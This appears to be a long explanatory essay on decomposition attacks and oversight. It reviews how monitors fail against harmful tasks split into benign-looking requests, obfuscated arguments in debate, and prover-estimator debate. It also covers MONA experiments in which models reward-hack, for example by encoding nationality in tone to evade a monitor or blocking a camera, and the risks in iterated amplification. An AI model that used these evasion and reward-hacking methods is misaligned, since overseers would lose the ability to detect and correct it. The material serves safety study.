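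| Overseer | Attack success | Matched benign requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Best practical monitor within the limits | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Perfect record of the pieces each identifiable user has received | 100% | 0% |
| Perfect record of the pieces all users have received | 0% | 22.3% |
| Knows who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

The best practical monitor reads each request with a running summary of earlier ones. Three other monitors reduced attack success to about 94% but went over the 1% limit. The remaining four blocked no attacks.

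Perfect records didn't solve the problem. If the overseer keeps a separate record for each identifiable user, the pieces of an attack end up in different records and no single record shows the whole attack. With one record for everybody, the overseer stops every attack but also blocks more than a fifth of the matched benign requests, because requests from unrelated users add up to tasks that nobody is attempting.

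If an overseer knows who is combining the answers, it can wait until that person is one piece short, then refuse only the last piece. In the payroll case, the office would answer the first manager and refuse the second, while everyone else could still get both totals. This overseer needs to know where the answers go, but it doesn't need to understand the requests any better than the overseer with perfect records does.

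The monitors' suspicion scores also show that they could often recognise what a request would provide, but not whether someone would misuse it. Five of the eight scoring methods distinguished requests for a piece of some attack from ordinary traffic very well, with AUCs between 0.969 and 0.989. None could reliably distinguish the attacker's requests from the matched benign ones. Several had seemed able to, but the benign requests all began with the same 162 characters. Once the researchers deleted that opening, every method's AUC was between 0.49 and 0.54, about the level of guessing.

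The limits on false alarms were also hard to keep. On a separate group of tasks, the monitor that had done best blocked nearly all the attacks but also 64.7% of the matched benign requests. The researchers had set its threshold on other tasks, where it blocked fewer than 1% of benign requests. Against the monitors that did stay within the limits on the new tasks, attack success was at least 99% after one attempt and 100% after two.

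These results seem to contradict the gains that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found with clustering. A version of their method was among those that blocked nothing, but it gave nearly every request the same score, so it may not represent the original well. The two studies also used different harmless traffic. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues used general programming conversations, which seldom resemble the pieces of an attack, so similarity was useful evidence. Sun and colleagues included honest requests that provided the same thing as each piece, so clustering by similarity put honest users in the same clusters as attackers.

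Real traffic probably contains both kinds of request, in proportions the tests don't show. Models wrote the matched requests, and the tasks were all synthetic programming problems. The researchers also kept only tasks for which every piece had at least ten matched requests. This excluded tasks with a piece that hardly anyone else needs, which by their formula can be blocked with little disruption to other users.

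A service can overcome these limits by obtaining information that its ordinary records lack, or by controlling what people do with the answers. Sun and colleagues mention reliable ways to link identities, costs for opening new accounts, limits on repeated attempts and restrictions on how people can use an answer. These all make the service less private or less convenient for honest users. The payroll office, for instance, could let managers use a department's total inside its budgeting software without displaying it. This would prevent two managers from comparing totals, but it would also prevent a manager from putting the figure in a report.

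## Faults spread across steps that each look sound

An overseer who checks a model's argument step by step knows what conclusion the steps are meant to support, whereas a payroll office can only guess what someone will do with a total. But the conclusion can still be wrong when every step looks right, because each step has a small chance of error and those chances add up.

If an argument has 100 steps that must all be right, and each is independently 99% likely to be right, the chance that they all are is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To be 95% sure of the conclusion, the overseer would need each step to be about 99.95% likely to be right. In its 2018 talk on factored cognition, Ought similarly worried that even a low rate of wrong actions by software that would imitate its human workers could cascade.

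Errors often aren't independent. If they all come from one misunderstanding, they occur together, and a 100-step argument whose steps are each 99% likely to be right could itself be right as much as 99% of the time. At the other extreme, someone could put exactly one error in a randomly chosen step. Each step would still be 99% likely to be right, but the argument would always fail. An overseer who knows only the 99% figure can't tell which case applies.

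In one respect this problem is easier than protecting Ana's salary. If every step of an argument is right, including the steps that connect the others, the conclusion is right too, so separate checks can establish that the argument is correct. More accurate checks would help here, but they would not protect Ana's salary, because the office was right to release each of the two totals. But in practice people and models make mistakes, and an overseer may have time to check only a few steps of a long argument.

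### People who judge one step of an argument

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested how well people can do this, using arguments about film reviews. An expert read a whole Roger Ebert review and wrote a claim about it that they considered at least 90% likely to be true or at least 90% likely to be false. The expert then supported the claim with a small tree of subclaims, each backed by quotations from the review. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

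The judges had not read the review, and each saw only one step at a time. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges rated every step in its tree as likely to be valid.

The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 true and 25 false. People who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. The full trees had about four steps each, and at least four people judged every step. Ought therefore had to choose how to combine their estimates and how high the combined estimate must be for a step to pass. The results depended heavily on those choices.

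| Estimate used for each step | Needed to pass | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st percentile, close to the most doubtful judge | 23% | 91% | 42% |
| 25th percentile | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Median | 75% | 60% | 25% |

The setting in the first row accepted 11 claims, only one of them false, but Ought chose that setting after seeing the data. With the other two settings, 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49% expected from accepting claims at random. One reason is that judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on average gave most steps a probability above 50% even when the claim was false.

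Ought examined nine false claims that got through under the middle setting. In eight, judges had failed to notice that a key piece of evidence was missing. One claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. Elsewhere the reviewer hinted at their real age, for instance by mentioning that one was a college graduate. But these hints were scattered through the review, and the rebuttals could include only about 200 characters of quoted text.

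A judge who read those quotations and thought the claim was probably true had answered reasonably. Ought describes such a quotation as making a claim seem more than 60% likely by itself, but less than 10% likely to someone who has read the whole review. The experiment most resembles a decomposition attack here, since a more careful judge with the same quotations could easily have reached the same wrong answer. Unlike a provider facing such an attack, Ought had someone on the overseer's side who had seen everything and could see the problem, but had no room to explain it.

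Other failures were ordinary mistakes. In one tree, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world. The subclaims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it was spreading, but not that the politics was why the reviewer was glad. The judges missed this gap even though they had all the information they needed to notice it.

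Ought concluded that judging arguments step by step can separate some valid arguments from invalid ones, but that the method was brittle even for arguments this short. It expected larger trees and better rebuttals to help, but in the experiment, trees with subclaims did not clearly do better than a single step from quotations to claim. Ought's own staff wrote the claims and the trees, and chose claims that suited small trees. Ought also noted that people without training in the task may be worse at supporting false claims than true ones. If that happened here, a skilled deceiver would have got more false claims through.

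### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) studied people trying to deceive a judge. The researchers had human debaters argue about physics problems in front of human judges. They chose judges who passed a test of critical reasoning and got at least one easy physics question wrong, so that the judges could reason well but still needed the debaters' help.

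Dishonest debaters found several tricks that a rule change could stop, such as making a series of true claims that together gave a false impression. Under the original rules, the honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims made in it. The trick works much like a decomposition attack, and the remedy is to check the claims together. A judge can do this because both debaters have to present their claims to the same person.

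They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. In these, the dishonest debater makes a long argument that contains a fatal error, but neither side knows where it is.

Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, an enormous number that is the product of two primes. A standard test quickly confirms that smaller numbers divide it, but finding those numbers is extremely hard. Suppose the question is whether it has any such factors. The honest debater reports the result of the test and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

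- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims is false, but to know which one to dispute, the honest debater would have to find a factor, which is too hard. The dishonest debater can keep dividing the ranges until there are thousands of claims, nearly all of them true. The dishonest debater can also copy the honest debater's complaint and say that the proof about the test must contain an error somewhere but that it's impossible to say where, so the judge hears the same accusation from both sides.

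Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work for long, because the honest debater could explain that errors in the proof are much easier to find than factors of the number. They also give a version in formal logic that is harder to object to. To defend a false statement F, the dishonest debater chooses a statement A that nobody can settle, and claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these claims is wrong, but nobody knows which. If A is false, the first is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong, because F is false.

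Each claim can be split again in a similar way, and the number of false claims stays at one. After seven rounds, 128 claims support a conclusion that is certainly false, yet each claim has a 99.2% chance of being true. A judge would have to check 64 of them to have an even chance of finding the false one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, they could construct arguments like this for every physics problem they were studying. The honest arguments looked similar. Some contained around 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on one of the final claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

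The evidence consists of worked examples, with no count of how often such arguments fooled a judge. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the reply was that nobody had tested this systematically. The logical construction still shows that the problem is possible in principle.

A program could check every step if both debaters wrote out their arguments in full, but *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version people can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own working is short. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a long argument deserves trust only if checking random steps would probably reveal a flaw. That could be because the argument is short enough, or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

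Like the splitter in a decomposition attack, the dishonest debater spreads the problem across many pieces, and an overseer who checks only a few will probably find nothing wrong. But an overseer who could check every step perfectly would find the argument's false claim. The honest debater also knows the conclusion is false and can say so. The payroll office had no false statement to find, and nobody to warn it that the two totals belonged together.

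### Prover-estimator debate

If neither debater can find the flaw, the rules could ask for something easier. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which one model, the prover, defends an answer and the other, the estimator, only has to give reasonable probabilities. It works as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question. The estimator gives a probability that the right answer is yes. The system draws an answer at random using that probability, and the prover gets a small reward if the draw agrees with its own answer.
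2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the question into a few subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The system uses those probabilities to draw a true-or-false value for each subclaim, and works out what these values imply about the original question. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it predicted, and loses if the difference goes the other way. Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.
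5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 start again with that subclaim as the question.
6. At the lowest level, a person judges the claim directly, and that verdict replaces the random draw.

Suppose the prover defends a false answer with an obfuscated argument made up of four subclaims. Exactly one is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give the original answer a probability near zero while estimating that one subclaim is false and that each is 75% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from comparing them.

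The prover can still pick a subclaim and bet that 75% is too low. If a person then judges that subclaim, the prover wins 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 one time in four, which averages out to zero. The prover can expect to profit only if it knows more than the estimator about where the flaw is.

#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Both use d, the number of levels in the argument, and ρ, a measure of how sensitive the argument is to small errors.

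- **Completeness:** Suppose the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and the argument is stable enough. Then an honest prover's average reward is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all questions, no matter what the estimator does.
- **Soundness:** For any prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average reward below c/ρ^(d+1) + η. Here c is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, and η is an error that the estimator can reduce by using more computing.

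With ρ = 2 and d = 3, a prover that is always honest can expect at least 1/16, or 0.0625, while one that answers 80% of questions correctly can expect at most 0.05 plus η. Training would therefore favour the honest prover as long as η is below 0.0125. The estimator needs somewhat more computing than the prover, and the amount grows with 1/η², so halving the error takes about four times as much computing. The amount also rises exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small.

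#### The stability assumption

An argument is ρ-stable if small errors in its subclaims can't affect its conclusion too much. More exactly, if each subclaim's answer has at most probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most probability ρε of being wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. To remove that majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, would have to be wrong. If someone chose that quarter at random, each favourable study would have a 25% chance of being overturned, and the conclusion would have a 100% chance of falling. The second probability is four times the first, so ρ is 4.

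A 100-step argument in which every step must hold is much less stable. If one step chosen at random is wrong, each step has a 1% chance of being wrong but the argument is certain to fail, so ρ is 100. If the argument needs every subclaim at each level, the protocol has little advantage over checking random steps. The protocol helps most when a conclusion rests on many partly independent pieces of evidence. Mathematical proofs seldom work like that, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could support mathematical claims with proofs that a computer can check.

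Stability affects only whether an honest prover can win. A prover with a correct but unstable argument will lose on average, because the protocol can't distinguish that argument from an obfuscated one. Users of the method would therefore miss some true conclusions, but the guarantee against false ones would remain.

In a version dated July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Three researchers who have since joined as authors found and corrected the error.

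Nobody has yet shown that models can learn to play this game well. The proof establishes that a suitable estimator exists, but its method of constructing one requires the right answers to all the questions. A developer wouldn't have those, so training would have to find a good estimator some other way. The guarantee also concerns average rewards, so the judge may still be wrong in a particular debate.

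The estimator has two advantages over a provider facing a decomposition attack. It sees all the subclaims at each level together, and the rules fix how they bear on the question. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what to do about debaters that hide information in their subclaims. A prover might answer every question correctly and still pass on hidden information through its choice of subclaims, and a reward for correct answers would not discourage this.

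### Harmful plans that emerge from training

A model can also learn a plan that nobody designed, in which each step looks harmless. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for good results, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the developer wouldn't want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls reward hacking multi-step if at least two steps are necessary for the reward and none of those is sufficient alone. Pramod and colleagues set a similar condition for a decomposition attack.

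Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for the rewards that follow it, so it finds plans whose faults are spread across several steps. An early step that earns no reward itself becomes more common if it makes a later reward easier to get. An overseer who checks each step separately may see no harm in the early step or in the later one that earns the reward.

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It changes what the model learns to maximise at each step:

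- **Ordinary training:** the reward for this step plus all expected later rewards.
- **MONA:** the reward for this step plus the overseer's approval of it.

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, made without seeing what happens. If a step is useful only as preparation for a trick the overseer hasn't thought of, the overseer has no reason to reward it. MONA can therefore discourage a plan the overseer would not have recognised.

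#### Results in three test environments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three small environments, using the same rewards for both.

In one experiment, a Gemini model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct test cases and another for passing them. Under ordinary training it learned to write test cases that were correct but trivial, sometimes all with the same answer, so that poor code could pass. Its reward rose while its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA the model earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had instructed the model to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and they suspect this affected what it learned.

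The loan environment more closely resembles a decomposition attack. A model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then approved or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers had designed the synthetic data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70% of the time.

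Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone. It noted a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh applicant with almost nothing left over each year, but warned of an extremely low margin for an English applicant with the same finances. The monitor saw no mention of nationality, and the text used to make the decision contained none. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the model's decisions changed. With MONA, the decisions stayed the same, and the model scored about as well as it could without using nationality.

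It is unclear how much the monitor contributed to this. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still hid it. They think the model was already inclined not to mention nationality before training, so the experiment may not show a model learning to get around a monitor.

The last environment was a simple grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes into the hole for double the reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended.

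#### What approval must leave out

The protection depends on where the approval comes from. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the rewritten text, and used the result as the approval. The model soon learned to signal nationality again, because it could still influence the copy even though it could no longer coordinate with its later self.

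An overseer who relies on better-informed advisers may have the same problem. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer who asks a prediction market how well a rewritten application will do. Traders might notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the text without knowing why it would succeed.

MONA has drawbacks even with good approval. Models trained with it will usually earn less reward, and they won't learn excellent strategies that no overseer would have foreseen. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, that top players at first took for a blunder. The researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, for which they thought monitoring should be tried first.

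MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take a single step, such as writing code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's report *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026), current agents often cheat this way. MONA removes only the incentive that training creates, so a model with another reason to follow a harmful plan could still do so.

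This limits how much the idea can help against decomposition attacks. A developer chooses what to reward a model for during training, and so can stop rewarding the combined result. But an attacker who splits a task benefits directly from the combined answers, and the provider can't control that.

#### A follow-up in 2026

In the preprint *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, independent researcher Heath (2026) reused the grid environment but replaced the ideal overseer with one that had to learn from examples.

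| Training | Blocked the camera for a double reward | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from result files that the original team released, so they don't independently replicate the experiment. The third row is new but hard to interpret, because agents that seldom complete even the simple task have had little opportunity to discover a more complicated trick. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the low success rate to too little training.

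Heath's overseer also required someone to know what the hack looked like before training started, and MONA is meant to work without that knowledge. The overseer combined two models, one trained to predict the intended behaviour and the other to predict the hack, and rewarded the difference between their predictions.

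## Whether the attacks carry over to iterated amplification

A decomposition attack depends on the splitter and the overseer wanting different things. In iterated amplification, the person who splits the question is also the overseer, and wants a good answer. The attacks are therefore a warning about amplification only if something else in the scheme can play the attacker's part, or if harm can arise without an attacker. The argument that they do carry over has four premises:

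1. Some harmful wholes have parts that no separate check would flag.
2. The workers in amplification see only their own part.
3. Something with a harmful aim can choose or steer the split.
4. Nothing that sees the whole stands between the parts and the result.

If all four are true, amplification can produce a harmful result even though an overseer approved every step. All four are true in the payroll case. Neither total is secret, the office judges each request separately, the asker chooses which totals to request, and nobody at the office sees the subtraction.

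Amplification assigns these jobs differently. The table also has a column for the finished model, which answers questions without splitting them into subtasks. H is the person who oversees training, X is the model being trained, and H′ is the model that learns to split and combine questions as H would.

| | Decomposition attack | Amplification during training | The trained model in use |
|---|---|---|---|
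| Who splits the task | The attacker, or a model working for the attacker | H, later mostly H′ | Nobody |
| Who combines the answers | The attacker | H, later mostly H′ | Nobody |
| Who sees everything | Only the attacker's side | H or H′ sees the question, subquestions and answers, but not how X reached the answers | Nobody sees more than the question and the answer |
| What the overseer checks | Whether each piece is harmful | Mainly whether answers are correct and useful | Whatever the developer's other safeguards cover |

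### Correct answers that add up to harm

Premise 1 is true of secrets. But H mainly judges whether answers are correct, and correct steps do lead to a correct conclusion.

A correct answer can still be harmful. If someone asks an amplified team what Ana earns, the team gets both totals and the subtraction right. Checking each step more carefully would only make the team reveal her salary more reliably.

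Correct answers to subtasks can also combine to cause harm that nobody intended. Suppose a city wants to save money by closing some night bus stops. H splits the question by route and asks three workers, one per route, which stop has the fewest night passengers. They correctly answer stops 14, 9 and 22. All three stops serve the same hospital, so closing all of them would leave its night staff without a bus, although closing only one would do little harm.

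The mistake is in the last step, from the three answers to the recommendation, and a perfect check of that step would catch it. But H has only three stop numbers. To find the problem, H would have to think of asking another worker whether any place would lose all its buses.

Even the checks on single pieces may be harder than the proposals suggest. According to *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), current oversight schemes assume that one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. But some subtasks require judgement, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about whether an AI system is scheming. Experts may disagree about that, and a wrong judgement could invalidate any safety assessment that relies on the experiment. Several judgements may also share a source of doubt, which makes them hard to combine. Splitting is still useful, according to the paper,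 as long as each subtask is easier to judge than the whole.

The success rates of decomposition attacks don't show how often harmless-looking pieces would add up to harm in amplification. In those experiments, the splitter was trying to get a harmful task past a model's refusals, and researchers often chose tasks that divide well. H isn't trying to hide anything and has to split whatever question comes up.

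### What the workers know

Premise 2 is true of Ought's set-up, but H can also tell the workers what their answers are for. If H says the city will close the stops they name, one of them might mention that stop 14 serves a hospital.

That helps only if the split includes the task's purpose. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on 191 questions, chosen because GPT-5-mini had little confidence in its answers. GPT-5-mini split each question into subtasks, answered them, and rated its confidence in each answer. Human participants saw the full list and supplied their own answers wherever that confidence was below 0.8. GPT-5-mini then combined everything into a final answer.

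The method raised accuracy by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts, 18 points on a set of very hard academic questions and 10 points on factual questions that require searching. It made no difference on three sets of questions about deception. Xu and colleagues suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was acting deceptively. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) says that in this failure "the evaluation objective disappeared at the decomposition step".

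For example, a splitter might ask what the user requested, what the assistant did, and whether its report was accurate. Workers could answer all three questions correctly without anyone considering whether the assistant had left something out on purpose. The participants in the experiment could see every subtask, so a narrow view of the task doesn't explain the result.

The evidence is limited because the experiments used only about a tenth of each deception dataset, or roughly 30 questions. GPT-5-mini also did all the splitting and combined all the answers, so a more careful splitter or combiner might have done better. In amplification, H does both, at least at first.

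### What the person at the top can see

Premise 4 is false for any question that H handles personally. H knows the question, writes the subquestions, and reads the answers before combining them, so H performs a joint check on every such question.

A developer can also record all of this, which avoids the main difficulty providers have with decomposition attacks. Sun and colleagues note that earlier monitors did well in tests where they could see the history over which answers were shared. A chatbot provider may not have that history, but an amplification team produces it routinely, so the limit that Sun and colleagues proved for unlinked requests doesn't apply. H can also refuse to continue without turning away an honest stranger, such as a manager who needs the same total for a budget.

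But H may see too little of the work to judge it. The three stop numbers are correct and easy to read, but they contain no sign of the problem. H could ask for maps, passenger surveys and a full explanation of each choice. With enough of that material, H would again be judging a whole task too large for one person, which splitting was supposed to prevent.

A person also handles only some of the questions. H′ produces most of the examples that X learns from, and for those, only another trained model has processed the whole task.

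The record is also shallow. After ten rounds, X may do the work of a hierarchy of thousands of people, but the record of the next team's answer would show only one question, a few subquestions with their answers, and a conclusion. Everything below that would have happened inside X. A developer could investigate a doubtful answer by giving the question to a new team, then do the same with that team's subquestions. This would show how a team might reach the answer, but X may have reached it differently.

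Even that one layer disappears after training. OpenAI describes the end result as "a totally automated system". Premise 4 is then true unless the developer adds a separate check on the finished answers.

### Who could steer the split

Premise 3 is the hardest to carry over from the attacks, because in the proposal a well-meaning overseer splits the task. A harmful influence would have to enter through the question, something a worker reads, or the trained models.

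#### A harmful question at the top

Someone might simply give the team a harmful question. During training, H reads the whole question and can refuse it, and X should learn to refuse similar ones. If H has the harmful aim, the overseer is the attacker, and H's checks won't help.

The finished model is more exposed to these attacks. In OpenAI's description, training starts with small subtasks and moves on to larger ones, so X learns to answer many small questions that come with little explanation. Members of the public could send it the pieces of a harmful task, as they can with any other chatbot. Amplification offers no special protection against this, so the model's provider would need to monitor conversations and accounts, as providers need to now.

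#### An input that corrupts a worker

Christiano was more concerned about workers that stop cooperating. He wanted each worker to be corrigible, which roughly means that it tries to help, is honest, and lets people notice and correct its mistakes. A corrupted worker might try to sabotage the group, for example by giving answers that corrupt whoever reads them.

If one bad worker is enough to ruin the result, the risk grows with the size of the team, just as small chances of error add up over a long argument. In 2016, Christiano proposed a remedy that he called reliability amplification, which replaces each worker with a small committee:

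1. Three workers discuss the question, and each proposes an answer or action.
2. Each votes for all the proposals it approves of.
3. The system picks one of the proposals with the most votes, at random if there is a tie.

In a committee of three workers, if each independently has a 1% chance of going bad, two or more will go bad about 0.03% of the time. This is the committee's failure rate in the best case, where two good workers can always outvote a bad one. To outvote it, the good workers must recognise each other's proposals as good, and the bad worker must not be much cleverer than they are. In a task with many steps, they also need a shared plan, so that the others can carry on if the worker who thought of it goes bad. Arguing also leaves the workers less time for the task.

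Committees help most with random failures. If a persuasive text would corrupt any worker who read it, all three members would fail together. Committees also don't help when no worker has failed. Three careful clerks would all release the total for Ana's four colleagues, because the rule allows it.

#### Keeping every input small

Christiano proposed security amplification to deal with texts that would corrupt any worker. It aims to build a team that is harder to attack than any of its members, by ensuring that no member reads the whole text. Suppose one particular sentence corrupts any worker that reads it. A team could give each word to a different worker and have others work out how the words relate, so that no one reads the whole sentence. The attacker would then need a text that still causes trouble after the team has split it up.

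Workers could handle a dangerously persuasive argument in a similar way. Someone might judge whether a conclusion follows from two premises while seeing only the argument's form. Christiano thought this approach might have a limit, because an argument could convince people who read it, people who saw only an outline of its reasoning, and so on at every level. He wasn't sure whether that would be an attack or just a good argument.

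He also sketched some mathematics for the idea. Imagine a random process that produces questions, and let µ(Q) be the probability that it produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q),

so questions that seldom come up by chance are complex. The hope is that simple questions contain no attacks, and that a team can always break complex questions into simpler ones.

Whether a subquestion is simpler depends on how many larger questions it could belong to. Half of the time, the process picks a question at random and then picks one of its N subquestions. If a subquestion Q′ could come from Q₁, Q₂ and others, then

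µ(Q′) ≥ (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

This guarantees that Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if Q₁ accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With 16 subquestions per question, the threshold is 1/32. A worker who received Q′ from this process should then be no more than about 3% confident in any guess about which question it came from.

"What do these four people earn in total?" is a very good subquestion by Christiano's measure because it could belong to dozens of ordinary budget questions. That also makes it useful as a piece of an attack. A worker might still be safe answering it if all the larger questions it could belong to were harmless, but if one of them serves a plan to expose Ana's salary, the worker can't treat that case differently. The protection against corrupted workers therefore makes premise 2 more true.

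Christiano wrote that his argument requires, among other things, a demonstration that the group is corrigible whenever all its members are, which he called an important open question. An attack spread over several inputs, each harmless to the worker who reads it, would exploit that gap. He later concluded that dividing inputs among workers couldn't provide security on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

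*Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguishes high-bandwidth oversight, in which a person has between fifteen minutes and a day to study whatever they like, from low-bandwidth oversight, in which a worker accepts inputs only from a limited set. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably contain no attacks and that a set of 10³⁰ would probably contain some. In ordinary English, that range corresponds to texts of about 10 to 38 words.

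Testing is possible at the lower end, 10⁸ inputs, but no team could test 10³⁰. Christiano estimated that one person could try about 200,000 inputs a year, so 10⁸ would take one person 500 years. He thought that people who deliberately looked for attacks would find them at least 10 to 1,000 times as fast as random testing, which would reduce the work to between half a year and 50 years.

A low-bandwidth worker has so few possible inputs that someone could write down the worker's response to each one in advance and replace the worker with a lookup table. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* therefore suggests that anyone who doubts that a vast number of copies of that table could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth workers could. With such workers, people would first have to work out explicit rules for reasoning, and the AI would learn those rules instead of learning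 to reason as people do.

#### Whether such a worker understands the job

The computer engineer Wei Dai doubted that workers with such a narrow view would still understand what they were helping with. He compared the problem to translation. A bilingual person can translate a sentence but can't write down everything they know about translating. They use much of that knowledge only when they read the sentence, so a team can't draw on it if nobody reads the whole sentence. Christiano accepted that loss and said that a team might eventually be reduced to advice such as consulting a dictionary.

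Dai argued that knowing how to help someone works the same way. A person who gets a request forms an idea of what the other person wants, notices when the wording is ambiguous, and weighs the request against that person's values, mostly without being able to explain how. Workers who see only fragments might take everything literally. If a user asked the system to make some money, for instance, it might secretly hack into a bank because its workers didn't know the user would consider that wrong.

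Christiano replied that this would be a failure of competence. The system would be incorrigible only if it had, for example, kept the hack secret to prevent the user from correcting it. He thought a system could probably learn to avoid such an obvious mistake, and hoped that teams would get better at understanding users as they grew. The teams might also learn from outside sources, such as books and other people. Dai thought consulting outsiders raised the same dilemma, since asking them about large chunks risks corrupting them and asking about small chunks loses the understanding.

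Some evidence suggests that small views can be enough. Christiano played three rounds of a game in which two debaters argue about what a picture shows, making simpler and simpler claims until the judge looks at a single pixel. He thought the honest debater could win quite easily. But the pixels determine the right answer about a picture, and there may be nothing equivalent for what a user would object to.

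Whether a worker is incompetent or has stopped cooperating makes little difference in an attack by pieces. A clerk who releases the second total may be trying to help the person who asked. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* also emphasises that Christiano never claimed his approach would rule out catastrophic actions or misunderstandings of what users want.

#### A model with aims of its own

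A trained model whose aims differed from H's would be the closest equivalent to an attacker. H′ writes most of the subquestions, so it could influence how the task is split. In the bus example, it could make sure nobody asked whether a place would lose all its service. Copies of X could also follow a common plan without exchanging messages because, as the same model, they would tend to make the same choices.

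Amplification trains X to imitate a team of well-meaning people and assistants, so X should have no reason to acquire such aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, agreed that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the original, but he doubted that anyone could produce one. A test can show that a program solves a Rubik's cube, but not that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. Likewise, people might be unable to tell an imitation from the original even though the two differ. Yudkowsky also thought that any model able to produce such close imitations would already be powerful enough to be dangerous.

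Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't realistic. He relied instead on a smarter overseer, such as an amplified team, that could examine the model's internal reasoning, and on methods for finding the situations where a model would behave worst. Splitting tasks doesn't solve either problem, and Christiano considered both hard. He said he would largely lose hope in his approach if either proved impossible.

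H still has an advantage over a chatbot provider, because H knows the original question and can check whether the proposed subquestions cover it before anyone answers them. Researchers have begun to run experiments on what happens when an overseer can't trust the splitter.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

Yudkowsky also had a broader objection that doesn't depend on premise 3. He argued that the system as a whole may not behave well even if every worker means well and nobody steers the split. He compared amplification to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a person who knows only English produces sensible replies in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use that understanding to order the food they like.

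Kind people could carry out the steps of a computation they didn't understand, and their kindness would have no effect on the result. Yudkowsky imagined workers who each have one day, enough time to learn algebra, and who must together invent an advanced method for training neural networks. None of them would understand the method well enough to tell whether the system was using it for good or ill. He concluded that amplification needs some assumption besides the good behaviour of its parts, and said he didn't know which one Christiano had in mind.

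Christiano answered that he had never argued that a system is aligned because its parts are. He thought a system becomes misaligned because of specific optimisation pressures, meaning that something in it searches hard for ways to achieve the wrong goal. He wanted to start with weak agents that contain no such search, combine them in ways that add ability without creating one, and repeat. He agreed that well-behaved agents could together carry out a harmful search, in which case amplification would have failed. He thought the remaining disagreement was about whether people can divide thinking into pieces, and that experiments on simple tasks could help settle it.

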